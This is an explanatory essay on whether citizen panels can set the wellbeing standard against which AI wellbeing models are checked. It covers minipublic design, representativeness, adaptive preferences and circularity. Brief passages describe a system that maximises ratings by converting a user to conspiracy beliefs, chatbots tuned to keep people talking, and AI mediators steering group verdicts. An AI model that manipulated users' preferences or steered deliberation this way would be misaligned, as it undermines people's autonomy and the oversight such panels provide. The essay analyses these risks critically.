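# Citizen panels as a reference for what counts as wellbeing, with and without AI mediation

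## What it means to use a citizen panel as the reference for wellbeing

Wellbeing is how well a life is going for the person living it. AI systems now estimate parts of it from what people write and say, and checking those estimates requires a human standard. One possible standard is the verdict of a minipublic, a group of citizens chosen by lottery, and usually balanced by demographics, who learn about a question, discuss it and give a verdict. A reference panel is a minipublic whose verdict is the standard for checking or retraining a measure of wellbeing.

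A hypothetical company runs a chatbot and wants to know whether its users are doing well. It pays several hundred people to read conversations and rate how well each user seems to be doing. Engineers then use the ratings to train a learned wellbeing model, which is a model trained on human judgements to estimate how a person feels or fares. The model scores millions of conversations that nobody reads. The raters took it as a bad sign when a user told the chatbot about their day every evening, because few people did that at the time and most of those who did had nobody else to tell. Three years later the habit is common, even among people with partners and friends, but the model still gives these users low scores. The company has to decide whether the scores still mean what they used to.

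The company is invented, but its methods exist. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find signs of problems such as loneliness, low self-esteem and dependence on the chatbot. The classifiers asked a language model a written question about each conversation. The team checked the classifiers against a small set of internal examples and found that their results correlated with users' survey answers.

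MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a larger effort, with over 800 measures of chatbot behaviour drawn from experts and earlier benchmarks. A language model judges whether each behaviour occurs in simulated conversations. When outside experts reviewed 18 of the measures, their majority view matched the model's judgement in 83.3% of cases. But agreement among the experts ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 across measures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a match with the majority is weaker evidence where the experts were closely split. The scores also describe how chatbots behave, which the team acknowledge is at best a proxy for how users fare.

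### Why fresh ratings are not enough

The company can collect new ratings, but if the new raters see nothing wrong with the evening talks, their ratings won't show why. The habit may no longer go with loneliness, in which case the model is out of date. Or the raters, like everyone else, may have got used to shallower company and stopped noticing the loss. In that case the old model is right, and retraining it would remove the one instrument that still detected the loss.

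The company should also collect other data, such as how often these users see friends or whether they call themselves lonely, because part of the doubt is about facts. Even then, someone still has to decide whether an evening with a chatbot counts as companionship, and how much it matters if it doesn't.

Health researchers have seen this problem in patients and call it response shift. A person's rating of their own life can change meaning because their internal standard has changed, they now care about different things, or they define quality of life differently. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 interview-based studies of response shift. In one, 54% of patients who had received stem cell transplants indicated that their idea of a good quality of life had changed; some called theirs good "for their age". In another, men treated for prostate cancer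 remembered their sexual and urinary problems but left them out of their answers about general health because they didn't regard them as part of their health. Ten of the studies included other possible explanations, such as faulty memory, so the interviews don't prove that response shift occurred. But they make it risky to assume that the same score on two dates describes the same condition.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to split the company's problem into two debates. The conceptual debate is about whether a definition captures what people want it to capture, and the operational debate is about whether an instrument measures what was defined. Data bear mainly on the operational debate. Abstract concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts. An instrument that worked in one context also needs checking again in a new one, and three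 years of changed habits surely make a new context. Wallach and colleagues also see a practical benefit in separating the debates, because people with no technical training can then take part in the conceptual one.

Philosophers have debated what wellbeing is since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts their answers into three families. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that certain goods, such as friendship or knowledge, improve a life for reasons beyond the pleasure they give or the desires they satisfy. A related approach lists capabilities, the things a person is able to do and be. Social scientists often prefer life satisfaction, a person's own overall judgement of their life, although *Life satisfaction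 theories*, a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute, argues that this is a form of desire theory.

These views differ on the evening talker. If she enjoys the talks and wants nothing more, a hedonist and a desire theorist can both say that she is doing well, while someone whose list of goods includes friendship may say that she is missing something. Measurement can't settle which of them is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all of these theories ultimately rest on reflective judgement, including those that draw on empirical evidence. Alexandrova and Fabian, who study the measurement of wellbeing, write that defining wellbeing requires an evaluative standard, so value judgements enter even the most technical parts of measurement. The raters in the hypothetical case made such a judgement, although nobody had asked them to.

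### How a minipublic works

A reference panel would openly give that judgement to citizens and allow them time to think. Public authorities have plenty of experience with such minipublics, which are also called citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries or citizens' panels, among other names. The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 cases between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected participants. These took place in 28 countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In Germany alone, organisers launched or completed 58 minipublics in 2025, according to *2025 review* (2026).

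Organisers usually recruit members through a two-stage lottery, which Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė describe in an OECD study. They first invite a large random sample, at least 2,000 people in a small place and around 30,000 for some national processes. They then draw again from those who volunteer, so that the group roughly matches the population on age, gender, place and some indicator of income and education. The members then learn about the issue. Experts presented and answered questions in 79% of the processes, and members had the right to ask for more information or other speakers in 35%.

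Members then hold discussions in small groups and in plenary, with trained facilitators. In the process described by DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*, a guide for organisers, members draft recommendations over several rounds and then vote on each one, which needs 75–80% support to be included. Members should always have the final say over the wording. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* recommends at least four full days in person and a coordinating team independent of the authority that commissioned the work. That independence would matter a good deal if the commissioner were the company whose model is under review.

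Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* gives averages from the OECD's 2020 database. The average citizens' assembly had 90 members and met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks, while the average citizens' jury or panel had 34 members and met for 4.1 days over five weeks. The average for all types was 3.7 days over 6.6 weeks. Of the 289 processes, six were full assemblies and 115 were juries or panels, so a reference panel would realistically have about three dozen people meeting for about four days.

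### What the panel hands over

Three dozen people can set a standard for wellbeing, though they cannot rate millions of conversations. The standard consists of criteria, indicators and thresholds. A wellbeing criterion is a statement of what makes a life go well, such as not being lonely. An indicator is an observable quantity used to track a criterion, such as the share of users who say they are often lonely. A threshold is the level on a criterion that the panel judges good enough. For the evening talks, a panel might conclude that contact with other people is a criterion, that nightly chatbot use is no longer a good indicator that someone lacks it, and that one close friend is enough.

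Each of these conclusions would change a different part of the company's system. A new criterion would require new instructions to raters and probably a retrained model. A new indicator would change which evidence the company collects, while a new threshold may only change how low a score must be before the company treats it as a cause for concern. Citizens have the stronger claim to set criteria and thresholds, since these are mostly value judgements. Whether a survey answer tracks loneliness is partly a technical question, and a panel depends heavily on its briefing to answer it. Panels have already set criteria of wellbeing for other purposes.

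To test the model against the panel's verdict, the company would have to turn the verdict into rating instructions, have people use them to rate a new sample of conversations, and compare their ratings with the model's scores. Any disagreement could then come from the model or from instructions that poorly express what the panel meant.

### Legitimacy, stability and independence

A panel's verdict can serve as a reference only if it is legitimate, meaning that the people whose lives the model scores have a reason to accept this group setting the standard. Choosing the panel by lottery helps because nearly everyone has an equal chance of being invited, and interested parties find it hard to fill the panel with their supporters. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė concede that the method is statistically imperfect, though it yields a more mixed group than other ways of recruiting.

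A randomly selected panel on chatbots could leave out the people who matter most. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues in conversations. If such users make up 1% of the public, a random group of 34 has about a 71% chance of containing none of them, and balancing the group by age and gender would do little to change that. Organisers could also balance the panel by chatbot use, just as Climate Assembly UK in 2020 selected members partly by how concerned they were about climate change.

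Stability is the degree to which a panel, or another panel like it, would give the same verdict again when nothing relevant has changed. The company wants a standard that changes when people's lives do, so if it convenes one panel now and another in three years, it needs to know whether a different verdict reflects a change in people's lives or only the choice of a different 34 people. Thomas, Sims and colleagues (2016), in *CJCheck Stage 1*, point out that juries could use the same method and legitimately reach different outcomes. Of the 38 published studies of health juries they reviewed, none reported every item on their checklist, and only two covered the availability of the experts' presentations, which makes it hard to work out why two verdicts differ. Running two panels at once would give the company at least a rough idea of how much difference to expect from chance.

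Independence is the degree to which the panel's verdict is free of influence from the AI systems it is meant to check. A similar problem in medicine is incorporation bias, which arises when the test under study forms part of the standard used to check it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) gives the example of a study of X-rays and CT scans for finding faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study counted a fault as real if the surgeons decided to operate, but the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding. Such a design makes a test look more accurate than it is. Similarly, if a reference panel and the model share an error, they will agree, and nobody will see a reason to look further.

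### Two ways to lose independence

AI may have influenced the panelists before they are invited. A 2026 Pew survey, cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026), found that around half of American adults use chatbots, and many users report turning to them for emotional support.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with relying on a person's own ratings when a system can change what that person wants. In its example, a system can either expose an imaginary user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob currently never wants to see them, but he would always want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. He rates the first exposure −100 and each later one +100, because the first exposure changes his preferences. Over more than two steps, a system that maximises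 the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore always convert him.

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to hold. Most people will side with the original Bob, but the same mathematics also fits a story in which the influence seems welcome, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which Bob's preferences should take priority. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people form their preferences partly through dealing with AI, so the target AI is supposed to meet can change and is partly shaped by AI itself.

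The members of a reference panel come from a population that, like Bob, has already been partly changed by chatbots. Their approval of the evening talks is therefore weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. This does not necessarily make their verdict wrong, since people who have lived with chatbots for three years may simply know more about them.

A panel can also lose its independence when AI drafts or guides its verdict. An AI mediator is a language model that drafts, summarises or revises a group's shared statement from members' contributions. An AI facilitator takes part in a live discussion to prompt, summarise or steer turns. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* draws on 50 cases from 22 countries. It includes live facilitation and the analysis of citizens' contributions among nine uses of AI, and treats AI as a support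 for practitioners and participants rather than a replacement. The worry is steering, which happens when the mediator or facilitator systematically shifts what the group decides. Giving members the final say over the wording offers some protection, but less against omissions, because members vote on the text they are given and may not notice what a summary left out.

Organisers can close the second route by keeping AI out of the meeting, but the first stays open even then. Either way, AI helps to set the standard that people then use to judge AI, and it is disputed whether this circularity defeats the reference altogether.

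### What kind of evidence there is

No published study appears to have had a citizen panel set a standard for wellbeing and then tested a learned wellbeing model against it, so the evidence is indirect. Philosophical argument can help decide whether citizens have the standing to set such a standard, but not how well they would do it. The best evidence on that comes from panels that have set wellbeing criteria, which show what ordinary people produce when they take on the task, and from one standard that citizens have renewed since 2008, which shows how their verdicts change as habits change. Neither was set up to check an AI model.

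Comparisons between panels on the same question provide evidence about stability. Experiments on how AI changes people's views can indicate the size of the first threat to independence, though an effect on individuals may grow or fade once they argue with each other. Experiments with AI mediators and facilitators, and audits of the texts these tools produce, come closest to measuring steering, but a tool may shift a discussion of taxes more or less than a discussion of loneliness.

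## Arguments for and against letting citizens set the standard

A company could try to avoid the value judgement about the evening talks by defining "wellbeing" as whatever its model scores. Alexandrova and Fabian explain in *Democratising Measurement* why this would not remove the judgement. Wellbeing is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. In the definition they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, facts guide how people apply a thick concept, applying it supports conclusions about what to do, and interests and values determine which cases it covers. The company's score fits this definition because the raters looked at what users wrote, a low score is a reason to step in, and somebody had to judge that having nobody to talk to is bad for a person.

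### Three ways to handle a thick concept

Alexandrova and Fabian then argue by elimination. Researchers can redefine wellbeing as a technical term, make the value judgement themselves, or settle it through a legitimate political process. Physicists redefined mass as a technical term, and it doesn't matter whether Newton's mass is what people had meant by the word. Wellbeing researchers rarely say they are doing the same, but many pick a definition because it suits their data or matches earlier work. But everyone else still reads the word in its ordinary sense. A manager who sees "low wellbeing" on a dashboard will assume that something is wrong, and Alexandrova and Fabian hold researchers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen.

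Researchers who decide for themselves what counts as wellbeing at least admit that they are making a judgement. But no definition of wellbeing is clearly better than all the others, so it takes some hubris for experts to choose one for everybody. Their choice can also lead to coercion. For example, British economists identified mental illness as the strongest determinant of life satisfaction and recommended cognitive behavioural therapy as the most cost-effective policy. That advice becomes coercive if the state makes therapy a condition of unemployment benefit.

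That leaves the political process, which must at least take into account the value judgements of the people the research may affect. Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives doesn't meet this requirement, because nobody asks them whether a score out of ten expresses their view of wellbeing. Defenders of life satisfaction call it democratic because respondents apply their own standards.

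Alexandrova and Fabian accept two exceptions to the preference for a political process. Exploratory research far from any application can use a technical definition of wellbeing, and an in-house judgement is enough where a result holds on every definition. The company's model qualifies for neither exception if its scores change how a chatbot treats millions of people.

The argument from legitimacy is strong against a company that wants to decide alone. It is a weaker reason to use the panel's verdict as a reference, because a legitimate verdict can be inaccurate. If friendship improves a life whatever anyone thinks of it, as some objective list theorists believe, a perfectly fair process could still leave friendship out. Engineers who tested a model against that verdict would then mark the model wrong for correctly counting friendship as part of wellbeing. The best reply is probably that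 experts have no agreed way of finding the correct list either, so a fair process gives up less accuracy than it seems to.

Many economists and psychologists would still rather let experts set the standard. Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022) call this the social planner perspective in *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*. Planners want a single measure so they can compare people and programmes, which would be difficult if each locality agreed its own standard. They also doubt that people know what is good for them. For example, proponents of the claim that cigarette taxes can make smokers happier did not suggest asking smokers. The claim may well be true, but it is about what causes happiness and doesn't settle how much happiness should count against a smoker's freedom to smoke.

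### From being heard to deciding

The arguments so far do not require choosing participants by lottery. Alexandrova and Fabian propose a method that recruits people because they have a stake in the outcome, and they tried it with the anti-poverty charity Turn2us. It brings together members of the public, service providers and researchers, with no group dominating. Alexandrova and Fabian concede that it may not suit national statistics, where the people affected are far more numerous and varied.

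The principle that those affected should be heard does not by itself support letting a lottery-drawn panel decide, because such a panel would change both who takes part and how much power they have. A lottery picks people whether or not the model will ever score them, and a panel with the final word could overrule a specialist who pointed out that a survey question doesn't work. The argument would also need the premise that the panel can stand in for everyone affected.

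*The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt that small citizen panels represent the wider population. The median minipublic in the OECD's database has 40 members. If 60% of a population favours a policy, 95% of random samples of that size will show support between 45% and 75%. Balancing the group on a few traits helps less than people assume. To include every combination of four traits with five categories each, plus gender, organisers would need at least 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 members.

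Refusals are a worse problem, because a larger panel doesn't fix them. Across 343 cases with data, the median share of invited people who agreed to take part was 4%. Spada and Peixoto suspect that introverts and people who find deliberation unpleasant tend to decline. This might not matter much on most topics, but a panel asked whether an evening with a chatbot counts as company could be missing many of the people who would say yes.

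They advise against defending minipublics as miniature populations and recommend more modest claims, such as that a lottery makes it hard for an organised minority to dominate. That protection is still a substantial advantage for a company with money at stake. It supports giving the panel's verdict more weight than the company's own opinion, alongside a separate hearing for heavy users, but not treating the verdict as what the public thinks.

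### Sen on weights and public reasoning

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives the public a role for a different reason. Capabilities have no common unit, so somebody has to weigh them against each other. Suppose one user scores 3 out of 10 for company and 8 for peace of mind, while another scores 7 and 5. With equal weights, the second user is better off, by 6 to 5.5. If company gets a weight of 0.3 and peace of mind 0.7, the first user is better off, by 6.5 to 5.6. More data about the two users won't determine which weights to use.

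Sen thinks a society should settle the weights through open discussion, because a formula that experts choose also contains weights and only makes them harder to see. He doesn't require everyone to agree on a number. In this example, the order flips when company gets a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43. Panel members whose weights all fell between 0.5 and 0.7 would agree on who is better off, but a panel whose weights ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 would have to leave the question open. It would be useful for a reference panel to report whether its members agree on the order, since engineers would then know which of the model's rankings they can test.

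Sen also opposes fixing a list of capabilities permanently. He argued in 2004 that when India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on basic schooling and health and to worry less about whether everyone could communicate across the country, but that the internet had since made communication much more important. If Sen is right, we should expect a standard of wellbeing to change with the way people live, and someone has to keep the discussion of it going.

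Three dozen people meeting for four days are a small part of what Sen means by public reasoning, which also takes place in newspapers, elections and protests. It includes people from other societies, who can notice what the locals take for granted. A panel that hears only from its own members and a few national experts lacks this outside perspective.

### Adaptive preferences

Discussion starts from what people already want, and they may have stopped wanting what they can't get. Preferences that have shrunk or shifted to fit what a person believes is attainable are called adaptive preferences. The political theorist Jon Elster compared them to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. One of Sen's examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers called their health ill or indifferent, but only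 about 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were an especially deprived group. Averaging the widows' answers would have given a precise but badly wrong estimate of their health.

People may judge their own circumstances differently after discussion or education. Nussbaum describes women in a dry district of Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet showed no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They later demanded water and electricity from local officials. Similarly, Sen notes that people in the Indian state of Kerala, who live long and read widely, report more illness than people in Bihar, whose health is worse. Education seems to have taught people in Kerala to notice conditions that others put up with.

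In both cases people could compare their lives with something better, and in Andhra Pradesh the comparison came from outside. This suggests that discussion exposes an adaptive preference when someone in the room has what the others have given up on, or when a witness describes it convincingly. If everyone in the group has adapted and they hear no such witness, they will probably confirm the preference and become more confident in it. A panel on the evening talks would therefore need some members with plenty of close friends, and perhaps some who used to talk to a chatbot every night and stopped.

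Dismissing a preference as adaptive is also risky, because it assumes a view about what is good. Many people with serious disabilities rate their lives as good, and they object, with reason, when outsiders put this down to low expectations. They may have learned something about wellbeing that the outsiders haven't, and the same could be true of evening talkers.

Under the philosopher Serene Khader's more cautious test, a preference is suspect if it conflicts with basic flourishing, it arose in bad conditions, and the person would probably give it up in better ones. A company could test the last condition by helping some evening talkers join local clubs for a few months and seeing whether they go back to the chatbot afterwards. If most of them do, even with other people readily available, adaptation becomes a less likely explanation. The panel would still have to decide what the result means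 for the standard.

### Why outsiders should accept the verdict

Even a panel that deals well with adaptive preferences excludes nearly everyone. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if a panel's verdict binds people who took no part in it, they have to defer to it blindly. Pow, van Dijk and Marien set out the reasoning in *It's Not Just the Taking Part that Counts*. Outsiders haven't heard the evidence or weighed the arguments, and they can't vote panelists out, so they have no particular reason to endorse the result. Choosing panelists who share the public's views doesn't solve this, because deliberation changes minds and may leave the panel with views that most of the public rejects.

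Lafont (2017) points out that if the public is asked to approve a panel's verdict without knowing the panel's reasons, voters will decide on their uninformed opinions, and the benefit of deliberation disappears. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, she defends panels that help the wider public take part but have no power to decide for it.

Pow and colleagues reply that people outside a panel can feel represented by members like themselves. In their survey in Northern Ireland, people who saw a panel's members as like them were more likely to consider the panel legitimate. But this is a correlation, and people who already approve of a panel may be more likely to see its members as similar to themselves. Experiments that vary what outsiders learn about a panel are better evidence, although most of them concern climate or welfare policy.

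Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger (2024), in *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?*, ran the same experiment with 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Each person saw five pairs of imaginary panels with randomly varied features and chose the one they preferred from each pair. People liked the general idea, rating such panels 4.85 on average on a seven-point scale of appropriateness. But they were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a panel that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials, and 5.7 points more likely to choose a panel in which citizens sat with politicians, civil servants and stakeholders than one of citizens alone. These effects are modest, but the reluctance to give panels binding power appeared in all three countries.

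Spada and Peixoto warn that people see even slightly unrepresentative panels as less legitimate, and an Irish experiment with 1,308 people supports this. Every participant read that parliament had decided against their view on a universal basic income. Some read that parliament had acted alone, and others that a citizens' panel had first recommended the same decision. When the panel mirrored the population, participants rated the process about 60% of a standard deviation fairer than when parliament acted alone. That gain fell by roughly half if the panel had five percentage points too many graduates, or five points too many people who initially disagreed with the participant. It disappeared if the panel had twenty points too many who initially disagreed.

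In Luxembourg, researchers used a real panel, the national climate assembly of 2022. They told randomly chosen groups among 2,250 respondents one true fact about its members, for instance that 43% found politics very interesting, compared with 24% of the population. None of these facts significantly changed respondents' overall willingness to accept the assembly's recommendations, but some subgroups did react. Average willingness was 6.4 out of 10 among early sceptics who learned that the assembly had the same share of Luxembourg nationals as the population, and 5.9 among early sceptics who were told nothing. Early supporters became less willing when they learned that people with less education were under-represented. Composition may have mattered more in Ireland because the Irish respondents had just lost, whereas those in Luxembourg hadn't yet seen any recommendations.

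The experiment most relevant to Lafont's objection was Finnish. Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, described a real climate jury of 33 citizens to 2,992 people, using 16 versions of the description. The versions varied in whether they said who organised the jury, how its members were chosen and which experts they heard, and in whether they included an excerpt from the jury's statement. Only the excerpt raised overall trust, and only slightly, by about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper attributes over half of the variation in trust to the excerpt, but the sums of squares it reports imply less than 1%. The excerpt also recommended cheaper climate-friendly food, which few people would mind, so some of the extra trust may have come from agreement with that recommendation.

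None of this refutes Lafont, whose claim is about whether outsiders have good reason to accept a verdict. Someone who accepts it because the members seem like her is still deferring blindly. If anything, the Finnish result slightly favours Lafont, since people responded to the jury's reasons and hardly at all to how it was set up. The experiments do suggest that a company should publish the panel's reasons along with the standard, let users contest both, and describe the verdict as advice. It should also say publicly what it will do with that advice, because *Scaling Up* (Germann et al., 2022) found that a panel's gain in legitimacy can vanish when the authorities don't follow its recommendations.

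### The circularity argument

Lafont's objection would apply to a panel on any subject. A panel that checks AI faces another, which runs as follows:

1. A standard must be independent of whatever it checks.
2. AI has shaped the values of the people who would serve on the panel.
3. A verdict based on those values is not independent of AI.
4. So the panel cannot check AI.

Taken literally, the demand for independence would rule out much of ordinary science. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang has traced how people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, and later used thermometers to correct that feeling. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to a hand that has been in hot water, and the thermometer shows which feeling to distrust. The standard and the instrument influenced each other, and both improved.

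To check an instrument, a standard must be able to be right where the instrument is wrong. The problem here, as in the X-ray study, is shared error. Suppose the right score for an evening talker is 4 out of 10, but the model gives 7 and the panel, made more lenient by chatbots, gives 6. The company will see an error of 1 when the true error is 3. In general, if the model is off by *m* and the panel by *p*, the company observes only *m* − *p*.

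Experiments on AI's influence can partly test the claim that AI has shaped the panelists' values, but the claim doesn't specify which AI. The evening talks involve a chatbot, which may have changed people, and a scoring model, which was trained on raters' judgments three years ago and has never interacted with users. The panel may well share the chatbot designers' errors about what good company is, but it is much less likely to share the scoring model's errors, so it can check that model reasonably well. This check stops working once engineers retrain the scoring model on the panel's verdict, because the model then absorbs whatever influence the chatbot had on the panel, and the next panel will find nothing to correct.

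Even if chatbots have influenced some of the panelists' values, not all of the panel's judgments become unreliable. Chatbots may have changed what people think about spending an evening with a chatbot without changing what they think about pain or about having someone to call in an emergency. A panel could mark which of its criteria depend on attitudes to AI, and the company could rely more on the others.

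### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the panel can point out that parents, schools and advertising shaped people's ideas of a good life long before chatbots did, and that if this disqualified people, nobody could judge anything. They are right that outside influence alone shouldn't disqualify a panelist. But their argument would also excuse values that a company had instilled on purpose. Courts do disqualify jurors for some kinds of influence, such as taking the defendant's money.

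So it helps to separate influence from distortion. The philosopher John Christman suggests, roughly, that a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she been paying attention to it. A woman whose evening talks with a chatbot got her through a bereavement may be glad that she came to value them, but she may feel differently on learning that the company had tuned the chatbot to keep her talking. Organisers can apply this test by showing panelists how chatbots affect their users and then asking whether they stand by their verdict. The test's weakness is that people answer with the values they now have, as the imaginary Bob would after his conversion to conspiracy theories.

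A more practical reply is that partial independence may be enough. The panel that said 6 missed most of the model's error but still noticed that the score was too high. Doctors routinely work with imperfect reference tests. The company needs a rough idea of how much error the panel and the model share, which it can't get from the panel alone.

Reflective equilibrium is the approach that accepts circularity most fully. John Rawls used the term for the state people reach when they have adjusted their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit, with neither fixed in advance. The company could do the same by having the panel set criteria, the model apply them to new conversations, and the panel revise either its criteria or its view of the cases where the results are surprising. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that coherence adds little unless some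 of the starting beliefs are credible for a reason other than coherence. If the panel and the model began with the same mistake, they could keep it however many times they adjusted to each other.

### If everyone has shifted the same way

If chatbots have shifted all the panelists in the same direction, neither a larger panel nor more panels will correct this. Each panel's verdict is the one it would have reached without AI, plus the common shift, plus the quirks of that group and its members. Averaging over many panels shrinks the effect of the quirks but leaves the shift unchanged. Spada and Peixoto make the same point about panels that all exclude the same part of the population.

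Reflective equilibrium fails in this case, at least if the only participants are the panel and a model trained on its verdicts, because every judgment and principle they could adjust has already shifted. Panel members also cannot establish that their values were influenced without being distorted, because they would all assess the shift with their shifted values. Every value has causes, but that gives no reason to think this particular shift was harmless.

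The panel may still be partly independent if chatbots shifted some people's views more than others'. The company can then compare heavy users with light users and non-users. If non-users rate the evening talks at 4, light users at 5 and heavy users at 6, the pattern suggests a shift, and 4 is the best guess at the rating people would have given without it. It is only a guess, because people who already liked such talks may have become heavy users for that reason, and because non-users live among users and may have shifted too. If everyone shifted equally, the company can't detect the bias by comparing them.

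The company would then need evidence from outside the panel. It could look up verdicts from before chatbots were common, or invite witnesses from places where few people use them, in line with Sen's wider idea of public reasoning. It could also record facts that don't depend much on attitudes, such as how many users have someone who would drive them to hospital. Such evidence can show that a shift has taken place, but whether the shift was a loss is again a value judgement. A later panel could make that judgement more carefully if the earlier panel had recorded its reasons, because the later panel would then have to say which of those reasons it rejects.

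## Panels that have set wellbeing criteria

Ordinary people can set a standard for wellbeing. Groups in England and Finland have each done part of this in a day or a few evenings, though none produced a complete standard. It is much less clear whether other people would have set the same standard, or whether the standard is right. People in the West Midlands of England set thresholds on a scale that researchers had written, residents of a Finnish town chose indicators, and users of a British charity helped to work out criteria.

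### How good is good enough?

Kinghorn (2019), in *Using deliberative methods to establish a sufficient state of capability well-being*, asked 62 people how well a life has to go before the state can stop helping. They answered using ICECAP-A, a questionnaire about five parts of an adult's life: feeling settled and secure; love, friendship and support; independence; achievement and progress; and enjoyment and pleasure. Each part has four levels. For security, level 1 means a person can't feel settled and secure in any area of life, level 2 means they can in a few areas, level 3 in many and level 4 in all. A person's answers form five digits, from 1,1,1,1,1 to 4,4,4,4,4, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible states.

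The questionnaire follows Sen's capability approach, so it asks what people are able to do and have. NICE, which advises England's health service on value for money, allows researchers to use the questionnaire to evaluate social care. But the scale had no agreed point at which a person has enough.

Kinghorn posted invitations to randomly chosen voters in six areas, selected to include town and country and different levels of deprivation. Kinghorn began with a pilot workshop and added an eighth workshop at the end because turnout was poor. Excluding the eighth, 1.6% of the 3,485 people invited took part. Workshops had four to ten members instead of the planned twelve. Kinghorn and Afentou (2020), in *Proxy responses to ICECAP-A*, report that 42% of the same 62 participants were 65 or older, 61% were women, 89% were white British, and only two were under 25. Kinghorn calls them representatives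 of the public but sensibly does not claim that they were a representative sample.

Each workshop lasted six and a half hours. Participants learned about social care and public health, then, as practice, filled in ICECAP-A for themselves and for four fictional people, including a 19-year-old with depression and a 68-year-old with dementia. For the main task, Kinghorn told them that people below the good-enough level would have priority for publicly funded support, and that people at or above it would get none.

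Working alone, participants shaded the box for level 1 of each attribute, on the grounds that society wouldn't want to leave anyone there. They then moved up from level 2, shading each level they found unacceptable, and ticked the first one they found acceptable. The group compared and discussed the answers, and everyone repeated the task, entering their answers on voting keypads. Kinghorn picked two or three states from the results, and the group chose one by majority vote.

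Some participants who preferred higher levels thought it morally wrong to aim for anything less than a good life for everyone. Others wanted people to become strong enough to manage alone, which would also save money. Those who preferred lower levels worried that help would weaken people's motivation or that officials would intrude, and one man doubted that public services could provide "a box of love". Some participants changed their minds during the discussion.

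Several of these reasons are about what the state can or should do, and only indirectly about wellbeing. That was a fair response to the question, but it limits how others can use the threshold, because where people set a threshold depends on what happens to those below it. If a low score led only to a friendly message suggesting a local club, the same participants might have set the threshold higher, since a message costs little and intrudes less than a social worker. A chatbot company would therefore have to tell its panel what the threshold is for, and couldn't simply borrow Kinghorn's.

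### Nine people and a final vote

The final workshop brought together nine people from the earlier groups. Kinghorn had mostly chosen people whose own answers were close to their group's decision, with a few others for balance. They voted on six states over several rounds, discussing them after each round and dropping the least popular. In the last round, the state 3,3,3,3,3 won by six votes to three. A person in that state can feel settled and secure in many areas of life, be independent in many things, and have quite a lot of love, friendship and support.

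Three of the eight groups had nobody at the final workshop, and two of those three had met in deprived urban areas. The other groups sent one to three people each. At that rate, the missing groups would have added three to nine votes, which could have changed the result because the winning margin was three.

The groups had not agreed beforehand either. Some of the six options were the groups' own decisions, and others were the most common answers among all 62 participants or among men, women and different age bands. Those pooled answers produced only two states: 3,3,3,3,3 and, for people aged 45 to 64, 3,2,3,3,3, so at least four of the six options seem to have come from individual groups. The pilot group settled on 3,3,4,3,3, one level higher for independence. Eight groups with the same lead facilitator and scale apparently reached at least four different decisions, although studies designed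 to compare panels are a better test of agreement.

Raising the line by one level on one attribute can make a large difference. In Kinghorn's scheme, a person who falls below the line on any attribute falls short overall. With the line at 3,3,3,3,3, people have enough in 2⁵ = 32 of the 1,024 states. The pilot group's line, which is one level higher on independence, leaves only 16. The number of people with enough wouldn't necessarily halve, because people are not spread evenly over the states. But anyone who met the first line and is independent in many things but not all would now fall short. Participants set the level for each attribute, but the rule that falling below on one means falling short overall was part of the design.

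Researchers had earlier picked 3,3,3,3,3 as a simple and plausible illustration, and Kinghorn points out that the public then chose it independently. The match is weak evidence that the level is correct, because the scale could also explain it. Level 3 is the second-best answer on every question, and someone who finds "all areas of my life" too demanding and "a few areas" too little can only choose level 3. With six or seven levels, the researchers and the public might have chosen differently.

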